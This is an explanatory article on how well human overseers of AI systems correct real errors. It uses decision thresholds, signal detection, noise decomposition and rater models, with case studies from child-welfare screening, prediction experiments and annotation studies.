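# Do human overseers correct AI errors or mostly express their own correction habits?

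## What does it mean for a correction to follow an error or a habit?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer reviews an AI system's output and may accept, change or reject it. The output may be a diagnosis, a sales forecast, a decision to remove a post, or a score for the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Any change the overseer makes counts as a correction, or override, even if it makes a correct output wrong.

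Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. Many laws rely on people doing this well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-impact system, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk AI. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they create a false sense of security, because most evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require.

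A human check protects people only under certain conditions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open which conditions the checker must meet. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, changing many outputs does not show that an overseer is effective. Oversight can also introduce errors and biases of its own, as Gaube and colleagues note, so it matters a great deal why the overseer made a change.

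### Four reasons for one change

Suppose a hospital system proposes 50 milligrams of a drug and the pharmacist on duty lowers the dose to 40. The log shows one correction, which could have at least four different explanations.

The dose may be wrong. For example, the system might have misread the patient's weight, and the pharmacist caught the error when looking at the same chart. Lawmakers seem to have this case in mind when they ask for a human check.

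Or the pharmacist may know something that the system does not. The patient mentioned at the counter that another clinic had put her on a second drug, which her record does not show. The proposal of 50 milligrams was sound given the chart alone, but it was still too much for this patient. Such knowledge is usually called private information, and it does not always help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives examples of both sorts for bail judges. An aggravating risk factor that the algorithm leaves out may well predict misconduct, while the result of the local football team's last match does not.

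Perhaps, though, the chart leaves room for doubt, and the pharmacist would rather give too little than too much. Here the change comes from how she weighs the two possible mistakes. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, U the cost of leaving a wrong output alone, and O the cost of changing a right one. If a change would put a wrong output right, it pays on average whenever pU is greater than (1 − p)O, which comes to

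p > O / (O + U)

The value on the right is the overseer's threshold, or how much doubt she needs before she changes an output. If leaving an error is as bad as making an unnecessary change, the threshold is 50%. If leaving an error is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, and among outputs that just reach it, she will reasonably change nine correct ones for every wrong one.

The pharmacist may instead cut every dose of this drug by a fifth, whatever the chart shows, which would be a correction habit. If she lowered only this dose because the previous patient reacted badly, and would have approved it an hour earlier, the change is closer to chance.

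Error tracking is the degree to which corrections fall on wrong outputs, in the right direction and by the right amount. Catching the misread weight counts. Acting on the second prescription also counts, because the output was wrong for the case at hand, even if the system could not have known better. Corrections based on private information that is irrelevant to the case do not count, however sincerely the overseer believes in it. Neither do corrections made by habit or chance, even when they happen to fall on a wrong output.

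### Whose weighing of mistakes counts?

People disagree about the pharmacist who cuts the dose out of caution. One argument in her favour is that rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one often differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, her supervisors and her peers, but if she acts on an incorrect answer she may give the wrong dose. She therefore has good grounds for rejecting answers that are probably right. Angelova and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own measure. A judge who cares more about preventing new arrests than missed court dates could look unskilled on a score that combines the two, even though she only has a different aim.

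An overseer's threshold is how wrong an output must seem before she changes it, and she carries it from case to case. If she lowers it, she changes more wrong outputs and more right ones, without getting better at telling them apart. A cautious expert and someone who just likes to change things can look much alike in a log of overrides.

Much of the dispute is about who may set the standard for what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness under the provider's standard. But it is an open question whether an overseer at the company using the system has to adopt the provider's definition of fairness. If she leaves the shortlist unchanged, she has missed an error by the provider's standard, but possibly not by her employer's.

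Overseers can also have self-interested reasons for their weighing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* proposes a model in which a recommendation can act as a default, with a downside to departing from it. For example, a doctor may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure, and those consequences may be for herself rather than the patient.

An institution can reasonably treat an overseer's departures from its threshold for correction as a habit only if it has decided in advance how to weigh missed errors against unnecessary corrections. If it has left that decision to its overseers, the best it can do is measure their thresholds separately from their ability to spot errors.

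### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Grading an AI or its overseer requires a reference answer, either the later outcome or an expert judgement, to compare with both the output and the correction. An overseer overcorrects by changing an output that was right by that standard and undercorrects by leaving one that was wrong.

Most research on the subject describes these mistakes in terms of reliance on the AI, which can confuse newcomers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so over-reliance corresponds to undercorrection. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories that map more directly onto correction: correct adherence, detrimental adherence (undercorrection), corrective overriding and detrimental overriding (overcorrection).

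Now take 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and give the same 100 to two reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs left (undercorrection) | 4 | 16 |
| Right outputs changed (overcorrection) | 4 | 16 |
| Right outputs left | 76 | 64 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 80% |

Both reviewers changed 20 outputs. Someone who picked 20 of the 100 at random would, on average, pick four wrong ones and 16 right ones, which is exactly B's record, so B's corrections carry no information about which outputs are wrong. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, every change turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, so A raises the number of right answers from 80 to 92 and B lowers it to 68.

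A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these two people apart. Looking at a few of B's corrections would not help either, since four of them were real improvements and B could cite all four. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If a system is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final decisions can be 100% correct or only 33.3% correct, depending on which third they override.

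The rate at which people agree with the machine is the complement of the override rate, so it has the same flaw. It also gives identical records for an overseer who works through a case and independently reaches the system's answer and one who accepts that answer without opening the file. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases in which the person's own prior answer differs from the machine's, and it separates how often people follow the machine from how well they choose when to follow it.

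To learn that prior answer, researchers have to ask for it before the overseer sees the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such first answers to classify how people respond to advice. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep her answer or be misled, while a person who starts out wrong and gets right advice can accept it or reject it. An ordinary log of accepted and changed outputs cannot show these outcomes, because it begins after the advice has had its effect.

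Final accuracy can also mislead, although it seems a better measure and does rank A above B in the example. Suppose B puts in less effort and changes only five outputs, still at random. On average, one of those five will have been wrong and four right, so the number of right answers will be 77, nine more than before, even though B is no better at spotting errors. Mishra and colleagues point out that a team can improve either because people accept correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and that accuracy alone does not separate the two.

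Even a full count of both kinds of mistake can mislead. Suppose an overseer changes five of the 100 outputs, all of which were already right. She ends with 75 right answers, where accepting everything would have given her 80, so she deferred too little. But 20 of her 25 final errors are machine mistakes that she let through, so judging by the tally alone, she seems to have deferred too much. Guo and colleagues found such contradictions in published studies. They also object that the usual right-or-wrong count treats cases where the overseer and the machine were about equally likely to be correct the same as cases where one was far more likely to be. A reference answer shows what turned out to be right, which is not always what the overseer had reason to believe at the time.

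Unlike in the yes-or-no example, an overseer who correctly identifies a wrong quantity or piece of text can still make it worse. If a forecast is 100 units and actual sales are 120, raising the forecast to 110 halves the error, but raising it to 160 doubles it. The definition of error tracking therefore includes the direction and amount of the correction.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

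One correction habit is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and to scrutinise a case less because the system has already dealt with it. Green divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect advice despite contrary evidence.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than the alternative. The term comes from 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who chose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. Scholars disagree about how much a person must know about the algorithm's performance for the term to apply. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, use it only when people are clearly aware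 that the algorithm is superior.

Automation bias leads people to undercorrect, and algorithm aversion leads them to overcorrect. Each gives some protection against the opposite mistake. Someone who accepts everything, for example, never changes a correct answer. Counting only one kind of mistake therefore tends to reward the habit that produces the other kind.

The inclination to monitor automation too little and the propensity to trust machines can both be stable traits of a person, not just reactions to a particular system. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) treats the first as a difference between individuals and describes the second as a stable, trait-like tendency. Its evidence is an online questionnaire completed by 475 people, checked against what the same people thought they would do in imagined situations, so it captures how people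 describe themselves better than how they behave.

In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast the returns of investment funds and then decide whether to invest. Humans managed some funds and algorithms managed others, with nearly identical returns within each matched pair. Participants varied in how readily they backed the algorithm, for two unrelated reasons. Some expected worse results from it, while others required a higher expected return from an algorithm than from a human before they would invest. One overseer may therefore reject good advice because they expect the system to do badly, while another rejects the same advice because they need more reassurance before relying on it. Showing them the system's track record seems more likely to change the expectation than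 the need for reassurance. These tendencies are not entirely fixed, since participants who encountered an algorithmic manager first later demanded less of algorithms than those who began with a human.

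## How can corrections be split into error, overseer and noise?

If some people are quicker than others to distrust a machine, there should be a regularity in what they change. For corrections that have a size, such as a change to a dose or a sales forecast, a short sum separates that regularity from the response to real mistakes:

c_ij = a_j + b × e_i + p_ij + noise

On the left, c_ij is the correction that overseer j makes to output i. The needed correction, e_i, is the reference answer minus the output, so it is zero when the output is right. The number b measures how overseers respond to error. If b is 1, they make the whole needed correction on average, and if b is 0, their changes are unrelated to it. Overseer j's habitual shift, a_j, is the amount she adds or subtracts regardless of the output. Her stable reaction to a particular kind of case is p_ij. For instance, she may always correct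 upward on products that are on promotion. Noise is the part of the correction that would differ if she saw the same output again.

Suppose a system forecasts sales of 100 units and the shop sells 106, so the error e_i is 6. The planner usually takes 2 units off. She responds to half the error, which adds 3, the promotion adds 1, and a good mood adds 2. Her correction is −2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 4, which raises the forecast to 104 and looks sensible in the log. If the forecast had been exactly right, the same habits and mood would still have led her to raise it by 1 unit.

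*Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that a habitual shift might come from an overseer's attitude to AI. Among people checking AI-suggested labels, those with more negative attitudes to AI and automation made more corrections, and more of their changes were to labels that were already right.

A large p_ij is not necessarily a fault, since a planner who always raises the forecast for the shop next to the stadium may have private information. p_ij also reflects differences in skill. The equation uses the same b for everyone, so a planner who responds more strongly than average will have a large p_ij on the worst forecasts. With reference answers, an analyst can avoid this by estimating a separate b for each overseer.

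A b below 1 can also be reasonable, because overseers see only clues to an error. If a planner's clues are typically off by as much as the errors themselves vary, her best guess is half the error the clues indicate. Correcting by that amount gives her a b of 0.5 and makes her corrections as accurate as her clues allow.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture teams of friends shooting at a target. A team whose shots all land in the same place away from the bull's-eye is biased, while scatter is noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their ideas to cancer radiotherapy, gives their breakdown of the scatter:

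system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a consistent difference between people, such as one oncologist outlining larger areas for treatment than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases, such as one type of tumour. It includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences like fatigue. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

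The squares in the equation are variances (average squared distances from the mean), which add up if the parts of the correction are independent of each other. For example, if a team has b = 0.5 and reviews outputs whose needed corrections have a variance of 16, its response to error contributes 0.5² × 16 = 4. In this example, the other parts have variances of 4, 3 and 5.

| Part of the correction | Type of noise | Data needed to isolate it | Variance |
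|---|---|---|---|
| Response to error, b × e_i | None | A reference answer for each output | 4 |
| Habitual shift, a_j | Level | Several overseers on the same outputs | 4 |
| Reaction to a kind of case, p_ij | Pattern (stable part) | Several overseers and repeated outputs | 3 |
| Noise | Occasion | Repeated outputs | 5 |

Repeats are the most awkward of these to collect because people remember their earlier answers. But without them, nobody can tell an overseer's settled view of a case from a passing one. The difference between two corrections of the same output has a variance of 2 × 5 = 10 if one person makes both, and 2 × (4 + 3 + 5) = 24 if two people make one each. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for logic problems, testing whether a person's first answers are closer to her own later answers than to someone else's. If they were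 not, her apparent style would be mostly chance.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a skin-cancer study in which 116 clinicians each diagnosed 15 images, one of them a repeat. One repeat per clinician is enough to estimate occasion noise for the whole group, but far too few to estimate it for any single clinician.

The overseer must also have the same information both times. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes fingerprint analysts who judge the same print differently at different times. The difference is noise if the analyst sees only the print, but Kahneman calls it bias if she changes her mind after hearing about the ballistics evidence. Even a consistent person may look noisy if she has to choose between answers she finds equally acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore separates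 such forced choices from lapses of attention and from real differences in how people understand the task.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, formally makes this kind of split. It divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources, such as the raters, the cases and the combinations of the two. Hardy and Kim (2026) use it in *Knowledge without Wisdom* and prove that an analyst with only one observation of each combination cannot separate the highest-order interaction from random noise. The same limit applies here, so with single observations the 3 and the 5 in the example would merge into an 8.

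A simpler summary is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between the outputs. Here it is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. If only the ranking of outputs matters, level noise can be ignored, and the correlation becomes 4 out of 12, or 0.33. Averaging the corrections of five overseers reduces the noise variance from 12 to 2.4 and raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.63.

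The intraclass correlation measures only how much overseers agree, so a high value doesn't show that they track errors well. It will also be high if they all raise the same forecasts for the same bad reason.

### The same overseers with a better system

In the example, error tracking explains 4 of the 16 units of variance, or 25%. Suppose the developers improve the system so that the variance of the needed corrections falls from 16 to 4, while the overseers behave as before. Error tracking then contributes 0.5² × 4 = 1 unit, and the other components stay the same. It now explains 1 of 13 units, or about 8%, while the share due to habitual shifts rises from 25% to 31%.

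A large overseer share does not prove poor tracking, because the outputs may have contained few errors to track, or errors that were all about the same size. System noise² is 12 in both cases, which makes it, along with b, a better basis for comparing teams than any percentage. The same caution applies to Sibony's statement to McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance. The same managers with the same habits would produce a lower figure if their employees all performed about equally well.

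The improvement still matters a great deal for whether the team should correct anything. If the needed corrections and the habitual shifts both average zero, untouched outputs from the old system have an average squared error of 16. After correction, half of each error remains, which contributes 0.5² × 16 = 4, and the overseers add 12 units of noise, so the total is still 16 and correction has no net benefit. With the new system, untouched outputs have an average squared error of 4, and the same way of correcting raises it to 1 + 12 = 13.

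Averaging five overseers' corrections would lower those totals to 6.4 and 3.4, both better than leaving the outputs alone. A planner who knew the system had improved should also rely less on her clues and correct less.

Imperfect reference answers also distort the estimate of b. If they contain random errors of their own with a variance of 4, the estimate will be 0.4 with the old system and 0.25 with the new one, although the true value is 0.5 for both. The overseers would seem to have become less attentive just as the system became more accurate.

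### Sensitivity and threshold in yes-or-no decisions

Many overseers can only accept or reject an output. Signal detection theory, long used to study people watching for rare signals, suits these decisions better. It assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it is, and that she rejects the output if that impression is above her threshold. It also assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one further up the scale for wrong outputs. The distance between the two peaks is her sensitivity, usually written d′.

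Both are calculated from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs she changes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs she changes. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.842.

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Reviewer A, who changed 16 of 20 wrong outputs and 4 of 80 right ones, has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Her sensitivity is 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.49 and her threshold is 0.40. Reviewer B changed 20% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, so his sensitivity is zero and his threshold is 0.84. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a detector with zero sensitivity as unable to distinguish signal from noise. A positive threshold means a reviewer is reluctant to change outputs, and a negative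 one means the reviewer changes them readily.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Reviewer A with a lower threshold | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

In the bottom row, only A's threshold has changed, which raises her override rate from 20% to 35%. She now misses one error instead of four but changes 12 more correct outputs. If these are yes-or-no answers, she ends with 83 out of 100 right instead of 92. The new threshold is better only if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary change.

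We can also infer from her cut-off how she weighs the two mistakes, if she knows that one output in five is wrong. In the top row, an impression right at the cut-off is 2.7 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, so the output has about a 40% chance of being wrong. She is acting as if a missed error were 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary change. In the bottom row, the chance is about 8%, and she is acting as if a missed error were 11 times as bad.

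The threshold is only partly a personal trait. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can shift it in ways that measures of accuracy and reliance don't detect. In a plausible example from *Bias in the Loop*, annotators made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right label for anything they marked as wrong. They undercorrected more and overcorrected less, as they would with a higher threshold. The extra work is an obvious reason for the threshold to be higher. Accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%.

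Berger and colleagues applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answers conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Treated as corrections, they rejected 80% of wrong answers and 66% of right ones. That gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4, which means they were poor at telling wrong answers from right ones, and a threshold of −0.6, which means they tended to reject answers in general. These scores are not comparable with reviewer A's because they cover only cases where the person had already disagreed with the AI.

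Knowing whether people accept too little advice or have too little sensitivity helps in choosing a remedy. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more advice would have made people as accurate as a scheme in which a second person settles disagreements. On book reviews, where people (88%) and the AI (84%) were about equally accurate, only a large gain in sensitivity would have raised people to that scheme's accuracy.

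With graded judgements, an analyst can measure sensitivity without fixing a cut-off. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. If low agreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, for a sensitivity of about 1.1. Across all possible cut-offs, a planted error received less agreement than a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts could often sense the errors they let through, so a looser cut-off would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

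The method breaks down when the errors are too easy to catch. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers of another model's recommendations. The overseers caught nearly every planted error. But when recommendations came with a more detailed account of the checks behind them, the most susceptible overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in threshold, and they may well be right, but hit rates so close to 100% make it hard to distinguish such a shift from a loss of sensitivity. An overseer that caught 99% of errors throughout would have dropped from a sensitivity of 2.1 to 0.6. To keep the same sensitivity, it would have to catch about 99.995% in the end, and no test of ordinary size can distinguish that from 99%. A useful test needs errors that overseers sometimes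 miss. It also needs the rejection rates for both wrong and correct recommendations, which are hard to obtain where outcomes are missing, as when a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

### Strict raters and difficult items

Overseers rarely all see the same outputs, so a reviewer who rejects half of what she gets may be strict or may have had a bad batch. Rasch models address the same problem in exams, where a low mark can reflect a weak student or a hard question. The many-facet version adds the examiner, estimating student ability, question difficulty and examiner strictness together.

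*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to ratings of written summaries on a five-point scale, separately for human raters and for language models. For any two neighbouring points on the scale, k and k + 1, it has

log [P(k + 1) / P(k)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_k

where θ_i is the quality of summary i and ρ_r is the severity of rater r. The term δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension d (fluency, say), and τ_k is the difficulty of the step from k to k + 1. A rater who is one unit more severe has odds of going up a point that are 2.7 times lower. Where a milder colleague is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4, the stricter rater chooses the 4 only 27% of the time.

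The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters overlap. Two people who never rate the same summary can still be compared if a third person has rated some of each one's summaries. Without such a link, a strict rater with good summaries looks the same as a mild rater with poor ones. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses this approach to remove differences in severity from human ratings before they are used to judge an AI.

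ρ_r would correspond to the habitual shift in the equation for corrections, but nothing corresponds to p_ij. If a rater is harsh on only one sort of summary, an analyst has to look for that pattern in the differences between predicted and actual ratings. θ_i is the quality that best explains the raters' behavior, not a reference answer. Severity is also relative. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed language models on a scale built from human labels of hate speech and found that all of them flagged posts more readily than the median person, but this doesn't establish whether that person was right.

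### The bias that everyone shares

If every rater became one unit more severe and every summary became one unit better, θ_i and ρ_r in the Rasch equation would both rise by 1. The difference between them would stay the same, and so would every predicted rating, so no amount of rating data can distinguish the two cases. Analysts therefore fix a zero point, often the average rater, which treats any severity the raters share as zero.

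Similarly, subtracting one overseer's correction of an output from another's cancels b × e_i, which is the same for both, along with anything else the two corrections share. If a whole team lowers every forecast by 3 units too many, comparing its members with each other won't reveal the error. The back of Kahneman and colleagues' target likewise shows how tightly the shots are grouped, but not how far they landed from the bull's-eye.

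Collecting more opinions does not solve this. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy and each item's probable category together, using the raters' pattern of agreement instead of reference answers. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) extend it in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* to allow for items of unequal difficulty, and call the results "consensus categories". The term fits because, if most raters make the same mistake, the consensus will contain it, and the few who avoided it will look unreliable.

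Berger and colleagues' data suggest that people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. They simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time, even though the first person had got the case right. A second overseer is therefore least useful when the AI is wrong, which is when a team most needs one.

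Exposing a shared bias requires evidence from outside the group, such as a later outcome or an error known in advance. Hardy and Kim did this with scores that trained experts had given to mathematics lessons by US teachers of fourth and fifth grade. The experts had scored the lessons on several rubric dimensions, including behaviour management and how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. Hardy and Kim compared each score with an estimate of how much the teacher had added to students' learning that year. They treated the squared gap as the error and examined where its variance came from.

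| Source of variance in the experts' error | Share |
|---|---|
| Rubric dimension | 33.8% |
| Dimension combined with lesson | 25.2% |
| Rater combined with lesson or with dimension | 17.3% |
| Rater alone | 0% |
| Lesson alone | 0% |
| Remainder | 23.8% |

Knowing which expert scored a lesson did not, on its own, help predict the size of the error. Squaring the error hides whether a rater was too harsh or too generous, but the rater's share was still zero when Hardy and Kim kept the direction of the error. The judge's identity therefore mattered little in this real case, although individual experts did have some quirks about particular lessons and dimensions. There may be more quirks in the remainder, which includes the three-way combination of rater, dimension and lesson.

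The result may not carry over to people who check AI outputs. These raters were scoring lessons and had gone through certification and regular recalibration, which are meant to remove differences in severity. The result also doesn't mean that their scores tracked learning well. Hardy and Kim measured how often the experts' scores put pairs of lessons in the same order as the learning gains, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four dimensions they studied most closely. They expected a weak link, since one short stretch of a lesson gives limited information about a year of teaching. But the largest part of the error came from the rubric that all the experts shared, so replacing one expert with another would not have removed it.

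## Do overseers find errors when the errors are known?

Raters who agree about a lesson can still be wrong, and so can people who check an AI. The clearest evidence comes from cases where someone knows which outputs were wrong. Sometimes a system breaks and its owners later work out what it should have produced. More often, researchers deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, into the outputs and record who changes them. The results range from overseers who seemed barely affected by a faulty score to others who changed the worst outputs less often than the better ones.

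### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and a call worker decides whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and displays the risk as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score reaches 18, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

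The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

For cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they found that workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The outcomes also suggest that the workers had good reason to step in. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

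There is less evidence on scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. But a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) reports only 41 mistaken marks. If the first analysis had about as many, the margin of error on the 57% is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

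De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the underlying records was a key reason for the workers' success. Workers heard the calls and could open the county's data system, which still held the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions afterward, so their explanation is an informed guess.

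Workers could also have produced much the same pattern without noticing the fault, by ignoring the screen and judging every call on its merits. They did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before it arrived and 71% afterwards. But in the later version's data, 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have carried the mandatory mark lacked it, and workers investigated those about as often as the cases that had it. This still counts as error tracking, because workers departed from scores that were wrong and did so in the right direction, though they may not have detected the errors.

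The later version also makes a stricter comparison between underestimated cases and correctly scored ones with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the call worker. Adjusting for the worker removes each worker's general readiness to investigate, which is the habitual shift in the equation for corrections. The underestimated cases still had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated.

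That is more than correcting the fault alone would produce, since workers who followed the recalculated score would have treated the two groups alike. But the fault did not affect cases at random, and the underestimated cases seem to have been riskier than even the recalculated score indicated. Among investigated cases, the odds of services or a reopened case were 2.8 times as high for the underestimated group. The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, and the workers apparently knew things that it missed. So the study is good evidence that they responded to real risk, but it can't show precisely how much of the tool's error they corrected.

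Mistakenly marking a case as mandatory to investigate may have influenced workers. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with such a mark as without one, and marked cases were less likely to lead to services. Because there were only 41 cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint of automation bias. Such an influence would make sense, because workers had to ask a supervisor before declining a marked case but could investigate a low-scoring one without asking.

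The direction of an error mattered in another natural experiment. In 2012 Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Checking the arithmetic would have caught both kinds of error, so this looks more like a leaning towards leniency than error correction.

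### When the overseer knows no more than the model

The hotline workers had information about each family that the tool lacked. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested people without that advantage. It asked 292 participants in Switzerland, many of them university students, to predict how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, each listing nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family background. Each profile came with a recommendation, either from a statistical model that used the same nine facts or from another person. A random group of 184 participants could adjust the recommendation, while the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

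Participants who could adjust the recommendation did so 63% of the time and ended up slightly less accurate, although they felt more confident. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. They moved the recommendation by 6.9 percentiles on average, counting the times they left it alone. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped, random moves of that size would probably have added one or two percentiles to the error, rather than 0.6. The participants' adjustments may therefore have contained a little information, but not enough to offset the noise they added.

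Sele and Chugunova then looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they adjusted, they moved the bad recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the better ones by 11.3.

It is hard to see how anyone could have found those errors, so the result is weaker evidence against human oversight than it sounds. The model would be furthest off for students whose results didn't match their profiles, such as a keen student from a well-off family who did badly on the day, and nothing on the screen would identify those students. Participants also received no feedback to learn from. They tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, which may partly explain why they changed the most inaccurate ones less often. The experiment is more informative about what people do when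 they have no grounds for a correction, which is to make one most of the time anyway.

Sele and Chugunova also ran a cleaner test of habit. They selected recommendations so that the model's and the person's differed by at most two percentiles, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Participants were about equally likely to change either kind, but when they made a change, they moved the human recommendation by nearly a percentile more. This difference is small, but it can hardly have come from the quality of the recommendations, which were almost identical, so participants were responding to the label on a recommendation rather than to any error in it.

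### Which errors do people see?

Most overseers have something to check an output against, and whether they then find an error depends largely on what kind of error it is. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong, and participants could see the original table each time.

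| Type of error in the suggested figure | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Annotators could find the first two types by comparing numbers, but the third required them to understand the rules. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards their scores were wrong. If those four included one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong type of emission and one broken rule, annotators undercorrected about a third of the time. Since their overall accuracy was roughly 67%, they would also have changed about a third of the correct figures.

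Much of that overcorrection probably came from a single table in a BlackBerry report. The suggested figure was right, but annotators had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% handled it correctly. The rest made the same unnecessary change, so a team that checked its annotators against each other would have mistaken that change for a reliable correction.

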